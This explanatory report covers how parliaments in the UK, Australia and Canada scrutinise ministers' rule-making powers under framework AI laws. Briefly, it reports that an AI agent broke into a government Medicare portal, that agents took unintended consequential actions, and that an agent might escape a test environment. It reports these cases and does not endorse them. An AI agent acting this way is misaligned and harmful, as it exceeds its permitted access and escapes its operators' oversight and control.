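# Legislative Scrutiny of Ministers' Rule-Making Powers in Framework AI Statutes

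## What framework AI statutes are and why governments write them

A framework statute is an Act of Parliament that mainly confers powers and leaves much of the policy to rules that ministers make later. Governments have proposed several laws on artificial intelligence in this form. Typically the Act places a duty on companies that build or use AI systems, and it may also create a regulator. Ministers decide later which systems the duty covers, what the companies must do and how large the penalties for a breach will be. The form is much older than AI laws. British governments have used it for childcare, farm support, road haulage and welfare benefits, and much of the argument about it comes from those cases.

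### Acts, regulations and delegated powers

The UK, Australia and Canada make binding rules mainly through Acts and regulations. An Act begins as a bill, which members of both houses of parliament debate in principle, examine clause by clause, can amend, and pass. Regulations are rules that a minister makes without that process, under a clause in an earlier Act. Such a clause is called a delegated power, and a typical one reads, "The minister may by regulations specify the form of an application." Regulations bind people just as an Act does, so a company that breaks them can face a fine or a ban. Lawyers also call regulations secondary, subordinate or delegated legislation, and for most purposes these terms mean the same thing.

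Nearly every modern Act gives ministers powers to make rules, and few people object. A food safety Act might set the duty to sell safe food and the maximum penalty, and leave ministers to set the temperature at which shops must store fish. Even the House of Lords Constitution Committee, a stern critic of ministers' powers, called delegation necessary because it lets Parliament "focus on the important policy frameworks and decisions", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments*.

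A framework statute leaves the important decisions to the minister, as well as the details. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025), evidence that the parliamentary research charity gave to a Scottish Parliament committee, describes framework bills as ones that "contain powers rather than policy". The Lords committee that checks the delegated powers in bills treats a provision as framework legislation if its text is so minimal that later regulations shape what the Act does. This test does not depend on the number of powers, so an Act with a single power can be a framework statute if that power covers who has to obey, while an Act with forty powers over forms and fees may be an ordinary one. UK committees also call the extreme cases "skeleton" legislation. In 2015 the same Lords committee found "virtually nothing of substance" in the Childcare Bill beyond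 a vague mission statement.

### An invented example

Suppose a parliament passes an Act whose central sentence is "High-risk AI systems must meet prescribed requirements." In legislation, "prescribed" means "set out in regulations". Three further clauses allow the minister to define "high-risk", set the requirements and fix the penalty for a breach.

Parliament has decided here that there will be a category of high-risk AI systems, that they will have to meet some legal requirements, and that a breach will carry some kind of penalty. It has left everything else to a minister. Imagining two ministers who hold the same power makes it easier to see how much that is.

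| Question the Act leaves open | Regulations a strict minister might make | Regulations a lenient minister might make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems are "high-risk"? | Any system that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to diagnose patients | Only systems that control hospital equipment |
| What are the "requirements"? | Independent testing before release and after every major update | A one-page notice on the company's website |
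| What is the penalty? | Up to 5% of worldwide turnover | A fixed fine of £5,000 |

Both columns are consistent with the Act, so a member who voted for the bill allowed for either one. The member also allowed for the possibility that no minister ever makes the regulations, in which case the duty has no content and the Act can stand for years without binding anybody.

The sentence also has a less obvious gap. Its subject is "AI systems", which cannot pay fines, and Parliament has not said whether the duty falls on the company that developed the system or on the employer, bank or hospital that uses it. Who should bear the duty is one of the most contested questions in AI law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both UK houses, complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations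 that deploy their systems. Under the invented Act, a minister could settle the question in one line of regulations.

An ordinary Act on the same subject would list the high-risk systems, name the developer as the person responsible, require tests for stated hazards before release and cap the fine. It would still leave some details to regulations, perhaps the format of the test report, the regulator's fee and the date the duty starts. A member reading that bill could tell a constituent who would have to do what. Parliament could also take a middle course by listing the systems in the Act and letting the minister change the list. This would be a Henry VIII power, which is a delegated power to amend, repeal or disapply an Act by regulations.

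### The reasons governments give

Ministers' main argument for framework statutes on AI is that the technology changes quickly. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 speech announcing mandatory national standards, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" and wanted "the flexibility to keep pace with change". Events since then have given this argument some force. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports. By 10 November ministers had begun a review and announced that AI companies would have to report such breaches, but they still needed legislation to impose the duty, whereas a minister who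 already held a suitable power could have acted sooner.

However, a duty to report break-ins depends very little on how any particular model works, so Parliament could have written it in general terms before the breach. Speed is a better argument for letting ministers update a rule than for leaving the first version out of the statute.

UK precedent partly supports the argument from novelty. The part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill that dealt with charging points consisted entirely of delegated powers. Ministers said the technology was too new for anyone to know what regulation it would need. In 2018 the Lords delegated powers committee accepted this argument, which it rarely does, but still asked for tighter definitions of whom the regulations would cover. The Hansard Society, which generally criticises framework bills, names artificial intelligence among the fields where they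 can occasionally be necessary.

Governments also say that they need to consult before settling the details, and that officials, regulators and technical institutes have the necessary knowledge. A UK minister defended sector-by-sector rules to the House of Lords in July 2026 on roughly the second ground, saying that AI in drug discovery and AI in the classroom raise different issues and that the government takes advice from its AI Security Institute on what the models can do (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Few members of any parliament could draft a testing protocol, but deciding who should bear a duty or how heavy a penalty should be does not require technical knowledge. Governments can also consult before a bill as easily as after it. BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the public for views on the transparency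 of AI systems in the summer of 2026, and the answers could inform a bill just as well as regulations.

Governments also write framework statutes to save parliamentary time, since they have a limited number of slots for bills and long bills use up debating time. Canada's Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots, leaves dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP defended this by saying that a bill addressing all of them would run to 1,500 pages. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, called this implausible. The defence also rests on the assumption that a government must choose between putting every detail in the Act and putting almost none there. The Lords committee had called the same assumption "a false dichotomy" in the case of the UK's Medicines and Medical Devices Bill.

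Governments are less likely to volunteer some of their other reasons. The Hansard Society concluded from its research that ministers choose framework bills because they have not finished working out the policy, or because the form is administratively convenient. Sometimes two departments still disagree when the bill's slot in the legislative programme arrives, and the government introduces a framework bill as a compromise to meet the date. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a bill leaves details open because the technology is uncertain or because the government is, since the wording can be the same in both cases.

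### What Parliament gives up

The basic objection concerns amendment. Members can change a bill line by line, while they can usually only accept or reject regulations whole. Take the strict minister's regulations in the table above, and a member who approves of the testing rule but thinks that the list should also cover systems that decide welfare claims. If the list were in a bill, she could propose one extra line and ask for a vote on it. Faced with regulations, she can vote for a list she thinks incomplete or vote against the whole package and lose the testing rule too. Most members in her position will vote in favour or not take part. (Australia's rules are somewhat looser: either house can strike out a single provision, though it cannot rewrite one.)

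This helps to explain why defeats are so rare. Baroness Taylor of Bolton, who chaired the Constitution Committee, said that Parliament had rarely rejected regulations and thought that restraint right, but she also pointed out that the government can bring back a corrected version the day after a defeat. In principle, rejection can therefore work as a crude kind of amendment, though using it that way in the UK would take a considerable change of habit. The Hansard Society estimates that ministers sign about two-thirds of regulations into law before Parliament receives them.

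Parliament loses some scrutiny when a bill leaves the details to ministers, because members need something definite to argue about. The loss is smaller when the government has a solid majority, since it could defeat hostile amendments to a detailed bill anyway. In a 2014 study the Hansard Society followed several laws through Parliament, including the UK's Welfare Reform Bill of 2011, which one MP described as "skeletal in the extreme". Members did not have the details that would determine whether claimants ended up better off, and their engagement with the bill declined as it went on. The government made some concessions, but too few to make up for the missing detail. This is one case, and welfare is very different from AI, but missing detail should weaken scrutiny of AI bills in the same way.

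Delegated powers also outlast the ministers who ask for them. A minister may give sincere assurances about how she will use the power over "high-risk" systems, but a successor from another party can lawfully ignore them decades later unless Parliament wrote the limits into the Act.

### Three meanings of "executive overreach"

Critics of framework statutes often use the phrase "executive overreach" for three different complaints. Mixing them up causes confusion, because one complaint can be true of a government when the others are not.

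A bill can give ministers more power than they need. Suppose ministers say they only want to regulate AI in recruitment, but the bill's definition clause would let them regulate any software. The power is too wide as soon as the bill passes, even if no minister ever uses the excess. The Constitution Committee was addressing this problem when it said that broad or vague powers, sought for convenience or flexibility, are unacceptable. The remedy is to narrow the clause before the bill passes.

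A minister can also use a power beyond its legal terms. Under the invented Act, a minister might make regulations charging every AI company an annual levy. The Act allows requirements for high-risk systems but contains nothing about raising money, so a company could ask a court to strike the levy down. This is the only one of the three complaints that a court can normally put right. Framework statutes make it rarer because they grant wider powers, which are harder to exceed.

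The remaining complaint is that ministers lawfully settle major policy without a real parliamentary decision. For example, a minister might decide in regulations that facial recognition systems used by the police are not high-risk. The regulations could be within the minister's powers and follow every procedure, yet settle a question that divides the public without any member having had a chance to amend them. The Constitution Committee concluded that governments had used regulations inappropriately for significant policy decisions. Whether a given decision was significant enough to belong in an Act is a political judgement on which people will disagree in good faith, so a government's record in court does not show how often this happens.

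### Where the three countries stood in December 2026

None of the three countries has a general AI statute in force, and the UK government has set no timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a Commons committee on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and that he hopes for agreement among the G20 countries in November 2027. Parliamentary committees want the government to do more, and sooner. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers to access AI models among the gaps in UK safeguards. Meanwhile, ministers may gain powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for which the government proposed a new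 clause in October. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

Australia has announced several AI measures but has not yet enacted any of them. Albanese said in July that the government would aim to bring legislation for its AI standards to Parliament early in 2027. In November he also announced plans for security duties for developers of the most advanced models and a new regulator that could impose "significant" penalties, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. A narrower bill on automated government decisions, from independent MP Kate Chaney, has been before the House of Representatives since September.

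Canada is the furthest along, with a bill that has the features of a framework statute. Its first attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 before either house had passed it. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, reached the House of Commons in June 2026. It would bar under-16s from holding social media accounts and require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly". One AI safety advocate said in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that how much this requirement achieves will depend on details still to come. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the Commons heritage committee began its hearings in November and that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had testified by 5 December.

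## Who checks ministers' powers in the UK, Australia and Canada

A parliament can check a minister's rule-making power when it considers the bill that grants the power, or later, when the minister uses it. Most scrutiny committees do only one of these jobs. A committee that examines the bill usually has more influence, because members can still change the wording. A committee that objects to regulations has to persuade the minister to replace them or a house to reject them. The UK and Australia have committees for both jobs. Canada's federal parliament has one for regulations but none that specialises in the powers in bills.

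None of these committees can strike out a clause of a bill. Most can only advise, and rely on embarrassment and on members raising their points in debate. Three can also use procedural rules to delay a vote on regulations or start a process that can end in the regulations being cancelled.

### The Lords committees that examine bills

The UK's main check on new powers is the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, the group of peers that criticised the Childcare Bill. It considers whether a bill delegates legislative power inappropriately, and whether the bill gives Parliament an inappropriate degree of control over how the minister uses that power. According to its *Role of the Committee*, it does not consider the merits of the policy, so it would take no view on whether the government should regulate high-risk AI. It works from the delegated powers memorandum, in which the government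 lists every delegated power in the bill and justifies both the power and the procedure for using it.

When the Lords set the committee up in the early 1990s, its members decided that no list of criteria could define "inappropriate" and judged each power on its merits. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee still does this, but it now starts from principles published in its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?*. The main one is that the principal aspects of a policy belong in the bill and only the detailed implementation should be left to regulations. The committee also judges a power by what any future government could do with it, whatever the present minister intends. A department that says it needs flexibility must describe the circumstances that create the need. The committee does not accept that a power must be wide because a consultation has yet to happen or ministers have not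 settled the policy, both of which are common reasons for framework bills.

If the invented Act on high-risk AI systems were a UK bill, the committee would treat it as skeleton legislation and expect the department to say so at the start of the memorandum and explain why no other approach was reasonable. It would want a full justification for letting a minister define "high-risk", since it singles out powers to define a bill's key terms. If a breach were a criminal offence, the committee would expect the bill to state the maximum penalty.

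The minister also could not easily avoid scrutiny by putting the requirements in a code of practice or in guidance. The committee calls such documents "disguised" legislation when they have the effect of law, and regards mandatory guidance as a contradiction in terms. Even if companies only had to "have regard to" the guidance, the committee would want Parliament to have some control, because people normally comply with such guidance unless they have cogent reasons not to. Governments may well prefer codes for AI because they can revise them quickly. The committee reissued its advice as *Guidance to Departments* (2023), which is the version drafters should use.

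The committee normally reports after a bill's second reading in the Lords (the debate on its principles) and before committee stage (the line-by-line examination). The recommended minimum gap between the two is 14 days. Peers use the report to draft amendments. The Commons has no equivalent committee, so MPs usually finish with a government bill before anyone has reported on its powers. In September 2017, however, the committee reported on the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill while it was still in the Commons, because of its constitutional importance. An MP who wanted early advice on an AI framework bill could cite that precedent.

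The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's report on a bill may not cover powers that ministers add late. Its *7th Report* (2026), which covers the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, came out on 21 July, but the government did not propose its new clause on AI companies until October. The committee can also look at amendments, but only if it has time.

Ministers have undertaken to answer most of the committee's reports, although nothing obliges them to, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to the procedure recommendation*. The government's handbook for officials tells ministers to reply before committee stage, but the replies are often late. If a minister refuses a recommendation, a peer can turn it into an amendment and try to win a vote, but the committee itself can do nothing more and cannot delay a bill. In 2021 it invited the House to consider a "scrutiny reserve",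 which would stop the Lords from beginning committee stage on a skeleton bill, or one with exceptionally wide and poorly justified powers, until the committee had reported.

Refusals have become more common. The handbook's 2015 edition said the government usually accepted most or all of the recommendations. The 2017 edition dropped those words, and in the 2019–21 session ministers accepted only about 30%.

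The committee probably has more influence before a bill appears. Richard Heaton, then the head of the office that drafts government bills, recalled that officials used to ask for a clause that "allowed you to do what you liked because it was convenient". He thought the committee and its memorandum had made departments more careful. The cabinet minister in charge of the legislative programme went further in 2021, calling the committee's influence on bills "very profound". Both men were speaking well of their own side, and the committee doubted the minister's account, partly because nobody can measure powers that departments decide not to request.

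The committee can block one rare kind of regulation, the legislative reform order, which lets ministers amend Acts to remove burdens on business and others. If the committee recommends that an order should not proceed, the minister has to stop unless the House overrules the committee, according to *Delegated legislation and other matters*, a chapter of the House of Lords' procedural handbook. In 2018 the government abandoned an order on the levy that bookmakers pay to horse racing after the committee warned that it expected to use this power. Regulations under an AI Act would not come under this procedure unless Parliament wrote something similar into the Act.

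The House of Lords Constitution Committee reviews the same bills more broadly. The House appoints it to examine "the constitutional implications of public bills", according to the committee's report *The rule of law* (2025). It might be concerned by an AI bill that stops courts from reviewing a minister's decisions, for example, or lets a minister in London regulate a matter that belongs to the Scottish Parliament. Wide ministerial powers also concern it, so the two committees often criticise the same clause.

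The House of Lords Constitution Committee has also compiled the legislative standards from its past reports on bills. The compilation is useful for drafting amendments, although the committee warns that each standard should be read in the context of its original report. Both this committee and the Delegated Powers Committee can only advise. In a March 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) page, the Leader of the Lords explained that the government handles replies to both committees separately from its usual two-month target because their reports follow the stages of bills.

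### The UK committees that examine regulations

Once a minister uses a power, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments looks for legal defects. (A statutory instrument is the formal name for most UK regulations.) The committee has members from both houses and parliamentary lawyers to advise them. Its grounds for criticism, under the House of Commons' *Statutory Instruments (Joint Committee)* (2022) standing order, include:

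- doubt about whether the minister has the legal power to make the regulations, or an "unusual or unexpected use" of that power
- retrospective effect that the Act does not expressly allow
- unjustifiable delay in publishing the regulations
- defective drafting

The committee can add other grounds unless they concern the merits of the policy. It ought to catch an unauthorised levy like the one under the invented Act much sooner than a court would. But it would have no grounds to report a definition of "high-risk" that covered only hospital equipment, because the Act allows that.

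The committee can require a department to explain regulations in a memorandum or to send a witness, and it must let the department put its case before reporting against the regulations. Under the House of Lords' *Affirmative instruments* (2025) standing order, when regulations need a vote of approval, nobody can move the approval motion in the Lords until the committee has reported. The committee cannot hold up a Commons vote this way, as the Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on delegated legislation* (1996) noted. But most regulations that need approval need it from both houses, so the Lords rule is enough to delay them.

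The rule gives the committee limited power, because the minister can ask for the vote once the committee has reported, however critically. The Lords can also set the rule aside, usually for emergency legislation, according to UK Parliament's *Motion that Standing Order 73 be dispensed with*. More importantly, the rule does not apply to regulations under the negative procedure, which take effect unless Parliament votes them down. The drafters' choice of procedure in an AI bill therefore determines whether the committee can delay regulations made under it.

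The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, made up entirely of peers, deals with policy. Its *SLSC Terms of Reference* (2024) lists five grounds for drawing regulations to the attention of the House: they are politically or legally important, they may no longer suit circumstances that have changed since the Act, they may achieve their objectives imperfectly, their explanatory material is poor, or consultation on them was inadequate. The ground about changed circumstances is particularly relevant to AI, since a minister might implement a 2027 Act in 2030 on the assumptions that Parliament made about 2027 models. The committee could also report the narrow definition of "high-risk" that the lawyers had to let through.

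The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's strengths include speed. According to its *Role*, it considers each week's regulations at a Tuesday meeting about ten days later and reports weekly. It depends heavily on the department's explanatory memorandum, so a thin memorandum is itself a reason to report a regulation. The two committees overlap somewhat here, since both press governments to give Parliament the time and information it needs, according to the Hansard Society's *What is the aim of parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation*.

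The Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee cannot delay or reject legislation. It can recommend a stricter procedure for certain regulations that replace former EU law, but this power would not normally apply to regulations made under an AI Act. According to the committee's *Frequently Asked Questions*, peers often follow up its points in debate, and ministers sometimes respond with clarifications or concessions. The Commons has no equivalent committee, although MPs sometimes cite the Lords committee's reports.

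### Australia's two Senate committees

Australia's Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills does roughly the same job as the Lords' Delegated Powers Committee, but applies a broader set of tests. Under the Senate's standing orders, it looks for bills that delegate legislative power inappropriately or give Parliament too little control over its use. It also looks for bills that trespass unduly on personal rights, or make people's rights depend on vaguely defined official powers or on decisions that nobody can review. It examines bills soon after their introduction in either house, so its comments can reach members earlier than the Lords reports usually do. When it has a concern, it writes to the minister and publishes its comments in a regular *Scrutiny Digest*.

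Its members come from several parties and often agree. As chair, Senator Dean Smith said that government, opposition and Greens senators had all backed its report on the Environment Protection Reform Bill, which criticised the breadth of ministers' powers and the shift of core policy into regulations. Such agreement makes it harder for a minister to dismiss a report as party politics. But the committee can only advise, and the Senate can pass a bill over its objections.

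Australia's Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation, established in 1932, has much more leverage. It checks regulations against thirteen principles. Several resemble the legal tests of the UK's Joint Committee, such as compliance with the parent Act and clear drafting, while others go further, such as adequate consultation and independent review of decisions. Under one principle, the committee checks whether regulations contain "matters more appropriate for parliamentary enactment". It can therefore object when a minister has lawfully settled a question that should have gone to Parliament, but it does not judge the merits of the policy.

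The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how a complaint proceeds. The committee's staff usually begin by asking the agency for clarification, which settles many minor points. If the problem is serious or the agency's answer is unsatisfactory, the committee writes to the minister to ask for an explanation or a specific change. It also lists the regulations in its *Delegated Legislation Monitor*, which comes out in most sitting weeks. The minister can respond with an undertaking, a formal promise to amend the regulations, improve their explanatory statement or propose an amendment to the Act.

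Ministers have a reason to answer the committee because either house can disallow regulations. A member has 15 sitting days after tabling to give notice of a disallowance motion. If the correspondence looks likely to run past that deadline, the committee's chair gives notice first. Senators call this a "protective" notice because it mainly preserves the Senate's chance to act, and it can extend the period by another 15 sitting days. Under Australian law, if the notice is still outstanding when the extra time runs out, the regulations lapse without a vote. The minister therefore has to satisfy the committee or defeat the motion in the Senate, where governments often lack a majority.

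For example, on 10 February 2025 the chair, Senator Deborah O'Neill, gave notice of a motion to disallow parking rules for government land, and she withdrew it three days later (Parliament of Australia, *Disallowance alert 2025*, 2025). O'Neill belongs to the governing Labor Party. The committee always has a government chair and equal numbers of government and non-government senators, which helps ministers treat a notice as a legal complaint rather than an attack.

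The committee withdraws the vast majority of its notices after a satisfactory reply. This lets it obtain corrections without disrupting the government's work, but the corrections are often small. About nine in ten of the undertakings it obtained in 2024 were promises to amend an explanatory statement, not the rule itself. Some ministers were also slow to fulfil their undertakings, so since August 2024 the committee has published a list of those more than 90 days old.

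The committee has become increasingly worried about regulations that let computer programs make decisions in place of officials with discretion. In June 2024 it questioned officials about progress towards consistent rules on automated decisions, work that followed the inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. However, an Act can exempt regulations from disallowance. The committee can criticise the exemption, but it can no longer use the threat of disallowance to seek changes to the regulations, so anyone reading an Australian AI bill should look for such a clause.

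### Canada's committee for regulations

Canada's Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations has members from the Commons and the Senate. It presented its first report of the current Parliament, *Review of Statutory Instruments*, on 6 November 2025 (openparliament.ca, 2025), and the Senate adopted it the same day (Senate of Canada, *Scrutiny of Regulations*, 2025). By custom, the first report of a session contains the criteria the committee will apply.

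The Canadian committee that scrutinises regulations applies thirteen criteria, most of which concern legality. It asks whether the Act authorises the regulation, whether the regulation complies with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and whether it imposes a penalty or has retroactive effect without express authority. It also looks for unusual or unexpected uses of a power and for poor drafting. One criterion, similar to the Australian principle on matters for Parliament, covers regulations that exercise "a substantive legislative power properly the subject of direct parliamentary enactment".

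The committee reviews regulations after the government has made them, with no fixed deadline, and begins by writing to the department. If that fails, it can report a resolution to revoke the regulation after giving at least 30 days' warning. The resolution is adopted by default unless a minister forces a debate within 15 sitting days, and if both houses adopt it, the government must revoke the regulation. This power is strong on paper because parliamentary inaction favours the committee, rather than the minister as it does with a UK negative instrument.

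| Committee | Examines | Main test | When it reports | If ministers refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform (Lords) | Bills | Is the power, or Parliament's control of it, inappropriate? | Usually just before Lords committee stage | Advice only, except on legislative reform orders |
| UK: Constitution (Lords) | Bills | Does the bill raise constitutional problems? | In time for stages of the bill | Advice only |
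| UK: Statutory Instruments (joint) | Regulations | Are there legal or drafting defects? | Before the Lords vote, if one is needed | Can delay a Lords approval vote until it reports |
| UK: Secondary Legislation Scrutiny (Lords) | Regulations | Is the policy important, flawed or badly explained? | About ten days after laying | Advice only |
| Australia: Scrutiny of Bills (Senate) | Bills | Does the bill delegate too much or trespass on rights? | Soon after introduction | Advice only |
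| Australia: Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation (Senate) | Regulations | Do they meet thirteen principles? | Usually within 15 sitting days of tabling | Can give notice of disallowance |
| Canada: Scrutiny of Regulations (joint) | Regulations | Do they meet thirteen criteria? | After they are made, with no deadline | Can start the revocation process |

### What Canada's gap means for an AI bill

Bill C-34 shows the effect of having no federal committee to examine the powers in bills. For a similar bill in the UK, the department would have had to list each power in a memorandum, and peers would have had an independent opinion on those powers before proposing amendments. In Ottawa the bill went to the Commons heritage committee, which has to consider the whole policy. Its members can ask why the bill leaves the meaning of acting "responsibly" to later rules, but they have to divide their time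 between that question and arguments about teenagers, social media and chatbots.

The heritage committee has one advantage over the specialist committees abroad, because it can amend the bill itself. A single well-prepared member could do much of the Delegated Powers Committee's work and then move the amendments. But no member has a duty to do this, so clauses about regulations may pass without discussion if nobody takes an interest in them.

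After the bill passes, the Scrutiny of Regulations Committee can do little to make up for this. Regulations easily meet its test of legal authority when the power is wide. The committee could still argue that ministers had decided something that belonged in an Act, but the department would reply that Parliament had given ministers that decision. Revocation is also an awkward remedy under a framework law. If the committee got chatbot rules revoked, companies would be left with a vague duty and no details, and members might well prefer poor rules.

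For these reasons, Canadian members who want limits on ministers' powers over AI have to secure them while the bill is in committee. They can use the UK guidance, which is public. Departmental officials normally attend when a Commons committee reviews a bill clause by clause, and any member can ask them what a future minister could do under a clause, why the bill cannot contain the rule itself, and what would stop the minister from going further than the government now intends.

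## Finding what an AI bill leaves to ministers

A legislator can work out in one evening, from a bill's text alone, how much it leaves ministers to decide. First she lists every delegated power in the bill and records the same few facts about each. Then she strikes out all the powers and checks what the bill still requires, and of whom.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill is a good bill to practise on because it mixes firm duties with wide powers, and ministers kept adding powers as it went through Parliament. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which impose cyber security duties on companies that provide essential and digital services. In October 2026 the government added a clause about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often by operating other software.

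### Listing the powers

Searching a bill for the words that create powers will find most of them. UK drafters write "may by regulations", "specified", "prescribed" or "designated". Australian bills often use "by legislative instrument". Canadian federal bills tend to gather many powers into one long clause near the end, which begins "The Governor in Council may make regulations" (in practice, this means the cabinet). Definitions need a separate check, because a bill can state a firm duty in clause 5 and then, in clause 60, define the people who owe it as "persons specified in regulations".

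UK readers can start with a bill's delegated powers memorandum. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the first one for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) when it introduced the bill in November. The memorandum lists ten powers, all held by the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible.

The memorandum lists ten powers to make regulations, so it leaves out some other ways ministers can tell companies what to do. Part 4 of the bill allows the Secretary of State to direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security, and Part 3 allows the Secretary of State to issue a code of practice on how companies can comply with the regulations. The memorandum lists neither power, although it does include a power to change the procedure for issuing the code.

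The list also goes out of date. On 24 August 2026 the government proposed 64 amendments that would let ministers control the use of risky suppliers' products in essential services. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which by then was responsible for the bill, set out four more powers to make regulations in a supplementary memorandum, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The AI agent clause followed in October. The November 2025 list includes none of these, so the search is worth repeating whenever the government tables amendments.

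### Recording what each power allows

For each power, the reader should write down who holds it, what it covers, what limits the bill places on it, whether regulations made under it can create penalties, whether they can amend an Act, and which parliamentary procedure applies. Here are the three main powers in the bill as introduced, with the AI agent clause added for comparison.

| Power | What regulations can do | Limits in the bill | Penalties | Procedure |
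| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 24(3), "essential activity" | Bring new kinds of activity into scope | The activity must be essential to the economy or to daily life in all or part of the UK | None directly, but more companies can become liable | Affirmative |
| Clause 24(6), "regulatory authority" | Choose the regulators | The body must already have public functions | None directly | Affirmative |
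| Clause 29(1), security and resilience | Impose duties on companies and set up inspections, fees and fines | The rules must concern the security or resilience of systems that essential activities rely on | Up to £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | Affirmative in listed cases, otherwise negative |
| AI agent clause, added October 2026 | Define "AI agent" and loss of "oversight or control", and provide for inspection and testing | Depend largely on those definitions | Yes | Affirmative, according to the government |

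The powers have to be read together. Clause 29(1) covers systems used for essential activities, and clause 24(3) lets the minister add to those activities. Each addition extends the reach of clause 29(1) without changing its wording.

Some clauses that look like limits on a minister's power are only examples. The bill lists the kinds of requirement that regulations can impose on companies and the functions they can give to regulators, but DSIT describes both lists as non-exhaustive. The supplier amendments put "may in particular" before a list of things a minister can order a company to do, which normally means the minister can order other things too.

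Four of DSIT's ten powers let the Secretary of State change the Act itself. Two only allow maximum penalties to rise with inflation, which few people would mind. A third, in clause 40(5), lets the minister change what the minister's own reports on how the legislation is working must cover. The fourth, in clause 37(7), lets the minister change the procedure for issuing the code of practice, including the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny. This power is easy to overlook because it sounds administrative, but a minister could use it to weaken the checks on the minister's own code.

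Most powers are optional, but under clause 49(5) the Secretary of State "must" make regulations defining an "undertaking" and its turnover. The maximum fine for ignoring a national security direction depends on both definitions.

Lastly, the reader should compare what a department promises in its memorandum with what the clause requires. For the supplier powers, DCMS wrote that in practice ministers would not give directions until regulations had set time limits for their decisions. But the proposed clause on time limits provides only that the Secretary of State "may" make such regulations, and it does not require directions to wait for them. A one-sentence amendment could add that requirement.

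### Striking out the powers

The reader now crosses out every power on the list except the commencement power and reads what is left of the bill. The commencement power should stay in because it allows the Secretary of State to bring most of the bill into force, and without it even the firmest duties would never take effect.

Much of the original Cyber Security and Resilience Bill passes this test. The NIS duties would apply to operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the centre serves only its owner's business, and to companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of consumer appliances. Regulated companies would have to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a full report within 72 hours. An MP with a data centre in her constituency could tell the owner from the text alone whether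 the bill applies and what it requires.

Part 3 depends much more on its delegated powers, which are the ones in the table. Without them, it would impose duties on the minister and the regulators but none on companies. The bill is therefore an ordinary statute in some parts and a framework statute in others, so a single label would mislead. This is presumably why the Lords delegated powers committee applies its idea of framework legislation to individual provisions.

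The test gives the reader a short list of omissions to ask the minister about. It can't show whether those omissions were reasonable, since an Act might require very little on its face because the subject is unsettled.

### The clause on AI agents

The October clause followed a series of incidents over the summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons on 7 September, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described several cases in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. Some of these cases were reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. In each one, the operators set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The statement also cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had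 doubled every five months since late 2024.

The government tabled the clause 42 days later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with regulations and consultation with industry to follow. Under those regulations, the authorities could inspect AI companies, test their systems and impose penalties.

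Nearly everything else depends on two expressions that the clause leaves regulations to define. A minister could define an "AI agent" as a system that works on computer networks for hours without supervision, which might cover the products of a few dozen companies. If the definition instead included any chatbot that can search the web or book an appointment, the rules would reach thousands of firms that have built a customer service tool on somebody else's model. Loss of "oversight or control" could mean that an agent broke out of its developer's test environment, or that it deleted a file its user wanted to keep. Canada's lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act similarly left regulations to settle which systems counted as "high-impact".

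If the reader strikes out the power, the rest of the clause imposes no duties on developers. They would not have to report an incident, admit an inspector or test a model under it. If the bill becomes law, they will have no duties under the clause until a minister makes the regulations.

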